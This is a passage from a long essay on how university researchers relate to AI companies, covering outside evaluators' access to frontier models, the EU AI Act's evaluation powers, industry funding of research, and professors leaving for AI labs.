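None of the places Anthropic and OpenAI have announced went to a university. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that companies give outsiders structured access to make up for academics' shrinking role in examining large models. Anthropic and OpenAI have started to provide this access, but mostly to people outside academia.

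There are practical reasons for this. An evaluator needs staff who can work full-time in the company's offices for weeks, pass its security checks and keep its secrets. If a doctoral student did this work, the company could redact the main chapter of the thesis. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and its protocols include cooling-off periods, which could be awkward for students who hope to work there.

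Academics can instead apply for free use of public models. OpenAI's researcher programme has offered up to $1,000 of credit, and Anthropic has a similar scheme for safety research. That much credit is enough for many studies of bias or accuracy, but it doesn't let a researcher look inside the model. At $1 per task, it would pay for 1,000 tasks, which gives about a 10% chance of seeing the one-in-10,000 behaviour described above.

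University researchers may do more good by improving the methods that evaluators use. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An academic can use an open-weight model to develop a method for detecting deception, publish the method, and let METR or Apollo try it on a closed model. The academic gives up control of the final experiment, but other people can still check the method. A professor could also spend a leave with an evaluator, if the contract let them publish something afterwards.

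### Independence by permission

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people for the job, many of its staff have friends at the companies, and Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR. METR discloses the social ties and says it shares a building with employees of AI laboratories. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't make its examiners leave.

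METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company to criticise it. METR also takes no payment for its assessments, whereas Anthropic will pay Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself considers this arrangement worse than pooled or government funding. But a company can still revoke an honest evaluator's access. An evaluator that expects to need the company's permission next year has a reason to avoid some disputes, and outsiders will never see the ones it avoided.

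Academics who study social media have also had to depend on companies for access. For the 2020 American election, Meta worked with outside professors on experiments with Facebook and Instagram. The professors took no money from Meta and had the final say over the papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. He still called it "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a template, because Meta knew what data it had and the professors could ask only about data they knew existed.

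*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) also criticises the statistics. One of the experiments estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The result was significant by the usual standard (p = 0.015), but not after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Meta's researchers had used looser standards in papers about the benefits of its products. The correction was good practice in a study with many outcomes, so it isn't evidence that anyone hid a harm. But the inconsistency matters to a reader who combines the studies, because the literature will contain more benefits than harms even if every paper is honest.

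Some safeguards would help even while access remains voluntary. The company could fix the evaluators' term in advance and give up the right to end it early. It could also let a second evaluator see the unredacted evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the findings need to influence the company's decisions. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

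### What the law adds

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a model that may pose a serious risk. Academics can serve on the panel, which gives a few of them an official way to obtain evidence that companies would not share voluntarily. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so it can examine material that a company has good reason to keep from competitors.

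The Act's voluntary code of practice is more useful to ordinary researchers. Companies that signed its safety chapter promised to give enough outside evaluators free access to their riskiest models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promised not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused. The companies still choose the evaluators, but they must publish their criteria, and university groups can apply.

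American law gives outside researchers less help. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't clearly cover tests for bias and can't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on AI bias and other harms, partly because the obstacles came from companies' control of their own services rather than from the copyright rule at issue. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to give outsiders access.

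EU law gives researchers stronger rights to study social media than to study AI models. Under the Digital Services Act, a researcher vetted by a national regulator can obtain internal data from a very large platform to study certain risks to society, and the platform can't simply refuse. The AI Act has no equivalent, so a professor who wants the records of a training run still needs the company's permission.

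## Should academics take the company's money, computing power or data?

The companies that decide who may inspect their models also fund much of the research that outsiders do. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic committed $200 million to outside studies of how society could prepare for AI's economic effects (*A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, 2026). Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, studies how industries influence research. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (2026), she asks what harm this money will do to the "funding-starved social sciences".

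### What companies give, and what they control

Company support comes in several forms. The table gives typical terms, which a contract can change.

| Form of support | Who chooses the question | Who holds the data | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | The researcher, after the company has chosen the researcher | The researcher | The researcher |
| Sponsored project | Both, in a contract | Depends on the contract | The researcher, often after a company review |
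| Cloud or model credits | The researcher, often in an application the company approves | The researcher, on the company's machines | The researcher, within the terms of service |
| Student fellowship | The student and supervisor, after the company has chosen the student | The university | The student and supervisor |
| Internship | The company | The company | The company |
| Joint project | Both | Usually the company | Both, though company staff often need approval |
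| Conference sponsorship | The organisers | Not applicable | The organisers |

A gift formally leaves the researcher the most freedom, but the recipient usually hopes for another one. An intern has the least freedom, and the company may not let them publish their summer's work. The freedom in joint projects varies widely. In the 2020 election experiments, the professors had the final say over the papers, but Meta had to approve every experimental design.

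### Influence without instructions

A company can shift a field's findings without telling anyone what to find, by funding researchers whose honest work already suits it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". Suppose 100 researchers each publish one paper a year on whether a product is harmful. Half use a method that finds harm in 60% of studies, and half use one that finds it in 20%, so 40% of the papers report harm. The company then funds the second group until each member publishes three papers a year. There are now 200 papers a year, and only 30% of them report harm, although nobody has changed their method or altered a result.

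Something similar happened in heart medicine. Drug companies supported researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and these researchers often became prominent in the field. In 1989 a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

The wording of a call for proposals can also affect which researchers are selected. In an earlier programme, Anthropic asked for policy ideas that governments or organisations could adopt within 18 months, a deadline that favours modest proposals.

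Researchers may also censor themselves. A professor who needs a grant next year can guess which proposals a company would dislike and decide not to write them, which outsiders would never see. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) give the example of Toronto's Vector Institute, which got about a third of its money from industry and said little about ethical problems at the companies that funded it, though they admit there may be other reasons for its silence.

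Shared assumptions are harder to notice. People who have trained or worked at a company may come to treat a social problem as a technical one. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a workshop run by Google researchers that dealt more with protecting data from attackers than with privacy as a human right. Companies can also draw attention to causes of a problem other than their own products. Coca-Cola, for instance, has funded research linking obesity to lack of exercise. That research may be sound, but it doesn't examine the role of sugar.

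A company that controls the data can limit what researchers find out, even when they are free to publish. Academics who joined Meta's Social Science One programme waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that this was deliberate. In a newer project on teenagers' well-being, Meta is giving data to four laboratories but won't let them ask which posts a teenager saw. The laboratories therefore can't check a finding by Meta's own researchers that eating-disorder-related content made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3% for others.

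The best evidence that sponsorship affects results comes from medicine. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely to report favourable results. AI research has no review as thorough. In social media research, company support is highly concentrated. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* counted the years in which each of 1,210 authors had funding from a platform company or worked with its staff, and the top tenth of authors had 79% of the total. Authors with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had such ties. Company support may have helped them become prominent, as industrial selection would predict, but companies may also seek out people who are already prominent.

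### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, cigarette makers placed advertisements in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with health scientists, and set up a body to fund research. By 1986, the body claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Some projects looked for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received grants.

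The analogy works well in one respect, because a company can benefit from good, honest research. Peer review offers little protection, since reviewers can't judge a paper that nobody could get money to write. Google itself has used similar reasoning when it questioned a campaign group's critical research because Oracle, which had an interest in harming Google, had funded the group.

The analogy between tobacco and technology companies is weaker on intent. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents showing that the people who awarded the grants, usually lawyers, refused any proposal that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such documents from technology companies, and they don't claim that the companies set out to influence academia.

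Unlike tobacco, AI has many benefits, and most research on it doesn't threaten the sponsor. A chipmaker that funds work on faster training wants the right answer as much as the professor does. The conflict of interest is serious when a study's findings could lose the company money, as with research on harms, competition or regulation. Scientists could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but they often can't study a company's algorithm without its help, so refusing all contact restricts technology research more than it restricted tobacco research.

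Abdalla and Abdalla write that they chose the tobacco analogy partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because colleagues couldn't see how funding might sway them. It may make readers look harder at their own funding, but much of the reaction comes from the deaths smoking caused and the industry's deceit, the parts of the analogy that fit AI least well. In *The paper has been very divisive*, Williams (2021) interviewed Mohamed Abdalla, whose disillusionment with Google began during a 2017 internship there.

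The paper also counted how many computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had ever received a grant or award from a large technology company. Among those whose funding could be determined, 52% had. But the funding of 118 of the 267 professors was unknown, so the true share could be from 29% to 73%. The figure was 58% both for professors who had published on AI ethics and for AI professors in general, so these numbers are no evidence that companies favoured ethicists over other AI researchers.

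### Do company-funded papers differ?

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* examined the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. It counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as a company, not only Big Tech. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

| Funder named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Average age of the work cited |
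|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit body | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 5.03 years |

The gap in citations is large. The study's best-known figures are that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% and 2% in the other two groups. These figures are a less reliable comparison than the medians because they come from dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 500 if 500 of its papers have at least 500 citations each. Doubling the size of a group usually less than doubles its h-index, so this calculation favours the smallest group, which here is the company-funded one.

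The other two findings in the title are much smaller. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than average, but publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own kind even more. The difference in the age of cited work between company-funded and unfunded papers was only about three months. The study also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, and treats this as 13.3% of the variation. The usual calculation squares the correlation:

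0.133² ≈ 0.018, or 1.8%

None of this can show that the money changed the research. Companies may pick groups that already write popular papers, or fund subjects that attract citations anyway. Some authors also forget to acknowledge their funders. A company could help settle the question by choosing at random among good proposals when it can't fund them all, and letting outsiders compare the later work of the applicants it funded and those it turned down.

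### Conference sponsorship

Companies sponsor conferences to gain visibility and meet recruits, and organisers use the money to run the event. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) records 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies at leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. The share of conferences with a corporate sponsor rose from under half to over 70% in the late 2000s. The number of different sponsors almost doubled in the late 2010s, then fell somewhat after 2020, perhaps because many meetings moved online.

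Fewer than a fifth of the companies accounted for 80% of the sponsorships. They especially favored machine learning and computer vision conferences, and one vision conference had more than 100 sponsors in 2017. Sponsorship of theory conferences hardly grew.

The study shows which subjects interest companies, but it didn't test whether sponsors affected what the conferences accepted. It also counted sponsorships without measuring how much each company paid. Companies may have more influence when their staff help to organise a meeting. Abdalla and Abdalla found that all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with current or recent ties to a large technology company. The exception, a workshop on financial services, featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

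### Why accept

Some research is impossible without a company's help. No professor could have changed what Facebook users saw during the 2020 election without Meta. Marin, Stanford's open-model project, trains on chips that Google donates. Despite their criticism, Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want academics and companies to separate completely. They point out that collaboration can give academics data they couldn't otherwise get and bring academic ideas into products. Company engineers also know things that rarely appear in papers, such as how a system fails when millions of people use it, so a critic who has never worked with them may criticize the company for problems it fixed years ago.

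Students have even more to gain. A fellowship can pay for a student's research, and an internship gives access to large computers and often leads to a job. If a tenured professor refuses company money on principle, students may therefore bear much of the loss.

Public money is often scarce. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that the US government spent $267 million on grants for studying misinformation during the four years of the Biden administration. Anthropic's fund is for a different subject, but it is three-quarters that size.

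Refusing the money can also make industrial selection worse. If the researchers most worried about bias turn it down, the company will give it to others, who will then publish more.

### Which safeguards help?

Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers allow for bias, but it often doesn't happen. In the social media study, only 20% of the 295 papers disclosed a tie to a platform company, while public records showed ties for 49%. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Some of these ties may not matter, because the study defined them broadly. One recent paper written with a Google employee could count, even if the new work was about another company's platform. But outsiders can't easily find the ties that go undisclosed. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, only 14% of the years of company funding they found could be traced through published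 papers or lists of awards.

In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) wants social scientists to demand that their colleagues be more open about industry funding, and to encourage research that industry doesn't fund. Openness alone may not be enough. In experiments by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who didn't, and listeners didn't discount the advice enough.

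A written right to publish prevents the crudest form of interference, which is blocking a paper. In the late 1980s a drug company paid Betty Dong, of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug with cheaper alternatives. She found that they were equivalent, but her contract required the company's consent to publish, and the paper didn't appear until 1997. A better contract gives the company a fixed period, such as 30 days, to point out errors and confidential information, but no veto. It also covers what happens if the company ends the project early, since a company may withdraw if it sees results it doesn't like before they are published.

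The right to publish is worth less if the company can change what the researchers are measuring. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the 2020 election, and the published research didn't disclose them. A contract could require the company to report such changes.

A pooled fund separates the donor from the recipient. The Health Effects Institute, for example, has funded air-pollution research since 1980 with money from the US government and vehicle makers, and an independent board oversees it. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that confirmed a link between fine particles and early death, which supported tighter regulation.

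AI has similar arrangements on a smaller scale. The Data Sciences Institute's *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits* describes a competition at the University of Toronto. The institute will run the competition, and its existing programmes use panels of scientists to choose the winners. This limits Anthropic's influence over who gets the credits. But the winners can spend the credits only on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic decides whether to give more. A fund with several donors and a commitment of several years would be safer.

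Having several funders also helps a single laboratory. A professor can risk annoying a company that pays a tenth of the budget, but if a company that pays half withdraws, students may lose their places. However, AI companies may all want the same answer about whether to regulate AI, so at least one funder should have nothing to gain from the result.

Abdalla and Abdalla prefer ending or severely cutting financial ties, because disclosure reveals a conflict without removing it. This makes the most sense for people who study AI's harms or advise governments on regulation. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that academic authority depends on public trust in researchers' independence from commercial power, and even an unbiased study is of little use to a regulator if nobody believes it. The case for refusal is much weaker for someone designing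 a faster algorithm.

Some academics have gone beyond refusing money. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Kahn (2020), in *A.I. needs to get real*, reported that some researchers said they would stop reviewing papers by people at Google because they could no longer be sure the work was independent. A boycott like this does the company little harm and may leave its papers without some of their toughest reviewers.

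### The debate at the University of California

Arguments about company ties often mix different questions, as they did recently at the University of California. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reported in November that the university had agreed to a $1.2 million deal with OpenAI to give every student and faculty member access to ChatGPT. Faculty critics called the deal "unwise". The deal doesn't fund research, but the price is only about $4 for each of the university's roughly 300,000 students, and a university that comes to rely on such a low price has a reason to stay on good terms with its supplier.

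In the same year, the university's Los Angeles campus, UCLA, launched a $125 million semiconductor hub with Meta, Broadcom and three other companies. *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), a Daily Bruin column by the student Amelia Zai, discusses the hub and computer science laboratories' partnerships with companies such as Amazon. Her main fear is that researchers will help speed up a dangerous race, not that company money will bias their results. The safeguards above don't address this fear, because a study can be honest, fully disclosed and free to publish and still help a company do something harmful. Researchers who share her concern have to judge what the company is likely to do with their work.

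O'Connor's question about Anthropic's $200 million fund raises the problem of influence more directly. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund can support roughly seven to 40 projects. Anthropic says it is making large grants because it struggled to manage many small ones. But large grants could make a handful of teams prominent in a young field, which is how industrial selection works.

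Anthropic also chose the fund's five priorities. They include research on taxing computing power and automation, even though such taxes could cost Anthropic money. But the priorities mostly concern how society should adapt to AI, and none is about whether companies should release powerful systems more slowly. Anthropic does welcome proposals outside its list.

Anthropic wants researchers to share what they learn publicly at key milestones, which would make an unwelcome result harder to suppress. An economist who wanted to study a tax on AI companies would still need to know who chooses which projects get funded and whether Anthropic can delay publication, and should get both answers in writing before taking the money. Ideally, another funder would pay for a second study.

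## Should a researcher stay, leave or divide their time?

AI companies hire academics as well as funding them. In July 2026, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, and the physicist Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* takes these names from a report by The Information, a technology news site. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply this year.

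The departures extend beyond computer science. Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the study of language models' political slant, and the economist Chad Jones are both away from Stanford's business school this year. Their dean, Sarah Soule, worries about losing professors to AI laboratories, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). The Atlantic roughly counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, as 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) reports. Two studies from 2026 can show what share of academics leave, which a count like this can't, but their job records stop in 2021 and 2023.

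### Who leaves, and for how much

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census job and pay records between 2001 and 2021. They counted anyone who published mostly on AI or a closely related subject as an AI researcher, which included many doctoral students. They defined "industry" as any employer other than a university or college, so it included hospitals and banks.

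The share of AI academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by the early 2020s. In 2021 the rate was 6.6% for academics under 40 and 1.1% for older ones. At that rate, about 29% of the younger group would leave within five years. About 70% of leavers were still in industry five years later.

After 2017, young academics moved more often to large firms at least 20 years old, while their moves to other employers stayed flat. Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of this increase may only reflect Google's entry into that age group.

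The pay gap is enormous at the top:

| Annual pay of US AI researchers, in 2015 dollars | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,000 | $517,000 |
| Universities, top 10% | $184,000 | $186,000 |

Each figure is roughly the pay needed to enter the group. The gap at the top 1% is about $1.5 million a year, but few people will receive such an offer. Between 2011 and 2021, men earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women earned $113,000 in industry and $77,000 in universities. The university averages are low partly because they include students and part-time teachers.

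These figures leave out gains on shares that researchers had not yet cashed in, and they end before ChatGPT's release. Meta has since reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*).

### What happens to their research

Akcigit and colleagues also followed people who moved from universities to industry between 2004 and 2018, for three years before and three years after the move. They included only people who had spent four years in universities and then four in industry, and compared them with people of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same period.

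Three years after the move, the people who had gone to industry published 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group would suggest, were granted 530% more patents and earned 63% more. The percentages are easier to judge when applied to the leavers' averages before the move:

papers: 2.09 × (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.7 a year

patents: 0.06 × (1 + 5.3) ≈ 0.4 a year

On average, a researcher who left published about 1.4 fewer papers a year and gained about a third of a patent. The increase in patents sounds large because academics rarely patent anything.

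Comparing leavers with other people who changed jobs is better than comparing them with people who stayed, since anyone who moves may be unusually ambitious or unhappy. The two groups' output also followed similar paths before the move. But the groups still differed. The comparison group had published 3.39 papers a year and typically earned about $90,000, compared with about $57,000 for the leavers, if the study's logarithms are converted to annual pay, so many of the leavers were probably students or postdocs.

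Some of those who left may also have chosen a company because they wanted to stop writing papers. The 65% figure comes from people who left by choice and didn't come back, so it may exaggerate what would happen to a professor who insisted on the right to publish or returned after a year.

### What a conference paper does to a career

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used online professional profiles to follow 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Of those who finished a doctorate in 2005, 26% were on the tenure track three years later and 5% worked for one of six large firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft). For 2020 graduates, the figures were 15% and 11%. The six firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, so the study misses some of the most sought-after jobs.

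Researchers who publish at AI conferences often move to these firms, but they may have wanted to anyway. To find out whether publication itself makes a difference, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. ICLR makes rejected papers and their reviews public. Acceptance is partly luck for papers with middling reviews. When NeurIPS had two committees judge some of the same papers in 2014, the second rejected about 60% of those the first had accepted.

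The team gave extra weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in referees' scores, education and earlier jobs. For example, if students made up 60% of the accepted authors but only 40% of the rejected ones, each rejected student would count for more, so that students made up 60% of both groups. After this adjustment, the two groups should have had similar careers if ICLR had made the same decision about both.

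Having a paper accepted raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of the six firms by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was 9.4 points after three years for students and postdocs, and about 2 points for other academics. Among students and postdocs, the lasting increase in moves to large firms was confined to men. Women with an accepted paper were about 7 points more likely to be on the tenure track a year or two later. The accepted papers still had slightly better average scores after the adjustment, so a small part of the effect may be due to their quality.

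Miserocchi and colleagues then compared people who joined the six firms with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, those at the firms published 57% fewer papers a year relative to the other group, with a drop of 46% for AI papers and 65% for the rest of computer science. The team estimated from this that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year and 1,978 in other areas. By comparison, ICLR alone accepted about 3,700 papers in 2025.

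The team treats the estimate with caution because it is too high if researchers rush out papers to attract job offers, and too low if their output would otherwise have kept rising. The true loss is also smaller if universities fill the empty posts. When one candidate chooses Google, another usually gets the professorship and writes papers too.

The evidence on how moving to industry affects research quality is mixed. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after the move. In the later study, people who joined the six firms became more likely to write a highly cited AI paper, but less likely to write a highly cited paper in another area or to publish anything that others cited. Companies seem to get more influential work from their researchers on the subjects they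 care about, and the rest of computer science loses most.

### The case for leaving

When Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined DeepMind, she said she needed its data, computing power and budget for frontier safety research, according to 爱范儿. Her argument is strong for questions that nobody can answer from outside such a company, such as how a model's behaviour changes during a very large training run, but weaker for work that a university group can do with an open-weight model.

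Companies also offer skilled colleagues and better tools. Bharat Chandar and Frazier explain why they turned down the AI laboratories, but they also give a good reason to join one. They write that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for each day the median OpenAI researcher works, and that the staff use models months ahead of the public ones. A professor who stays may spend a year on work a company researcher could do in a few months.

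Influence on real systems is harder to demonstrate. Scott Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He designed a statistical watermark, a hidden pattern of word choices that would identify text written by ChatGPT. OpenAI built a working version but didn't release it while he was there. An outside academic could have invented the watermark but would have had little chance of getting OpenAI to build it, though even as an insider Aaronson couldn't decide whether it would be released.

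Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. In a letter quoted by Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't give a specific reason for leaving. People who resign publicly are a poor sample of safety researchers, since someone who quietly gets a safeguard adopted has no reason to publish a letter about it. But his experience suggests that a senior job may not bring control.

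A researcher should also ask whom the company would hire instead. If the next candidate would do nearly the same work, joining adds little influence, however important the job is. Joining may add more influence for someone with a rare skill, or someone more willing than the other candidates to object.

### The case for staying

Public scrutiny of AI depends on experts who work outside what Chandar and Frazier call the "Silicon Tower", the companies where knowledge of AI is concentrating. Research on AI's effect on jobs shows why this independence matters. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* describes a Google report that found AI was helping workers, not replacing them, a finding that major news outlets repeated in their headlines. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, who is on leave from Duke University, argues that his team helps policymakers by publishing quickly. The companies'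 findings may be right, but readers have more reason to doubt them than an independent professor's.

Academics also value the freedom to publish. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that company research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than jobs that forbid it. A 20% cut would reduce a company salary of $517,000 to about $414,000, still more than twice the $186,000 at the same level in a university. So the right to publish can make up for part of the pay gap, but a researcher who stays in a university at the higher levels must also value other things.

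Academics who are independent of companies can still face political pressure. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that American universities have lost large amounts of federal funding and face threats of investigation. They want universities to defend researchers against both political and corporate interference, but a professor who has just lost a grant may feel freer at a company.

Teaching may be the strongest reason to stay, because companies depend on it too. In Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington calls the hiring of professors a tragedy of the commons. Each company gains by hiring a professor, but together they reduce the supply of new experts they all need. In 2015, for example, Uber hired much of the staff of Carnegie Mellon's robotics laboratory.

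The supply of computer scientists has kept growing so far, which doesn't support his fear of a shortage. But departures can harm students in other ways. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after AI professors left for industry, fewer of their universities' students founded start-ups. University researchers also help build open models. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford, for example, developed the 32-billion-parameter version of Marin. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley, warns that moves to companies with closed models will weaken Western open ones.

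### Joint posts, leave and start-ups

**Joint posts.** A joint post lets a researcher keep teaching while using a company's resources. Yann LeCun remained a professor at New York University while he built up Meta's AI laboratory. Big laboratories once readily allowed such arrangements, according to Fortune (2025), but professors disagree about whether they have become rarer. In census records, the share of AI academics with a second job outside universities rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. These records miss most consulting, and because they end in 2021, they can't show which professors are right.

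The main drawback of dividing time between a university and a company is having less time for students. A professor who works four days a week for a company and supervises six students has about 80 minutes a week for each of them, and less if the professor also teaches. The professor may also know from the company that a student's idea won't work, but be unable to say so. Before the professor accepts the company job, both employers need to agree in writing on who owns new ideas and which research areas the students can safely work on.

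Taking leave lets a researcher work in industry while keeping the university job open. Gonzalez expects most colleagues now on leave to stay at the companies, although ideally they would bring what they learn back to the classroom. He says it would be very hard to give up industry's resources and return to students with little equipment. Aaronson returned to Texas after two years, but he is a theorist and needed less equipment than most.

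A department usually can't hire a permanent replacement for a professor on leave, so colleagues take on the teaching. A two-year leave also covers 40% of a five-year doctorate. Students should therefore have a second supervisor who knows their work before the leave begins, rather than wait to see whether the professor returns.

A researcher who leaves a university can found a start-up instead of taking an industry job. Founders choose their own problem and can build on software from their laboratory, as Berkeley researchers did with the data-processing tools Spark and Ray. According to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, Gofman and Jin counted 211 departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, of which 149 were for industry jobs and 62 were to found start-ups.

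A researcher who founds a start-up gains independence, but investors expect a product, and a founder may have less time for research than an employee of a large company. The independence can also be brief. Geoffrey Hinton sold a start-up from his Toronto laboratory to Google in 2013, and he and two of his students joined Google. A start-up makes most sense for an idea that needs customers and engineers more than it needs a frontier model, since a small company, like a university laboratory, can't afford to train one.

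### Students, junior professors and tenured ones

A doctoral student's options are wider than a professorship or a job at Google. Three years after graduating, only 26% of the class of 2020 had a tenure-track job or worked at one of the six firms. The other 74% worked for smaller companies, held less secure university posts or did something else.

Doctoral students can be tempted to leave for higher pay before they finish. Harvard pays its computer science doctoral students $4,205 a month, while company pay can start at $1 million, according to a press report quoted by Parekh in *AI*. A student with two years left would give up about $300,000 by turning down a job paying $200,000 a year, and $1.9 million by turning down one paying $1 million. The $1 million job is hard to refuse on financial grounds, but the $200,000 job is a closer call, since a doctorate and a few good papers may lead to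 a better research job later.

Students who haven't decided have reason to consider where they publish. Miserocchi and colleagues found that each AI conference paper before the doctorate was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance of starting at one of the six firms, while papers in other areas of computer science were associated with academic jobs. Some of this reflects what the students already wanted. Still, students who hope to become professors have less reason to publish at AI conferences than company hiring would suggest.

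An untenured professor has the most to lose from a temporary move. Universities often stop the tenure clock during leave, but rival researchers keep publishing. At the rates above, an average leaver would publish almost three fewer papers over two years in industry. A professor who stays for two more years can probably still get a company job, while one who leaves and publishes nothing may struggle to return. But waiting can mean earning less, because early employees gain most if a company's shares rise when it first sells them to the public. Soule lists these share offerings, data and computing power among the things drawing her professors away. An untenured professor should normally leave only if they have a written right to publish or are willing never to come back.

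Tenured professors can take leave at much less risk than researchers without tenure. If their main aim is public scrutiny, they also give up more by leaving permanently, because they lose the protection of tenure. Their best reason to go is usually to work on a particular question that needs inside access, and a fixed term is enough for that. Their students bear more of the risk than they do, so the timing should depend partly on when those students finish.

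### How universities can keep people

Universities can't outbid companies for the most sought-after researchers. The $1.5 million that separates pay at the top 1% would fund a 20% raise for about 150 doctoral students on Harvard's stipend. Sanders and Schneier want universities to raise stipends and postdocs' pay, and to limit pay growth for well-known professors.

Raising pay for junior researchers makes sense because AI academics under 40 leave about six times as often as older ones. Higher pay may keep few of those with million-dollar offers, but it could help someone who would prefer to stay and can't afford the rent. Limiting senior pay is riskier because a professor with an offer of $300,000 might have stayed for a rise, though a limit makes little difference to one whom Meta has offered millions.

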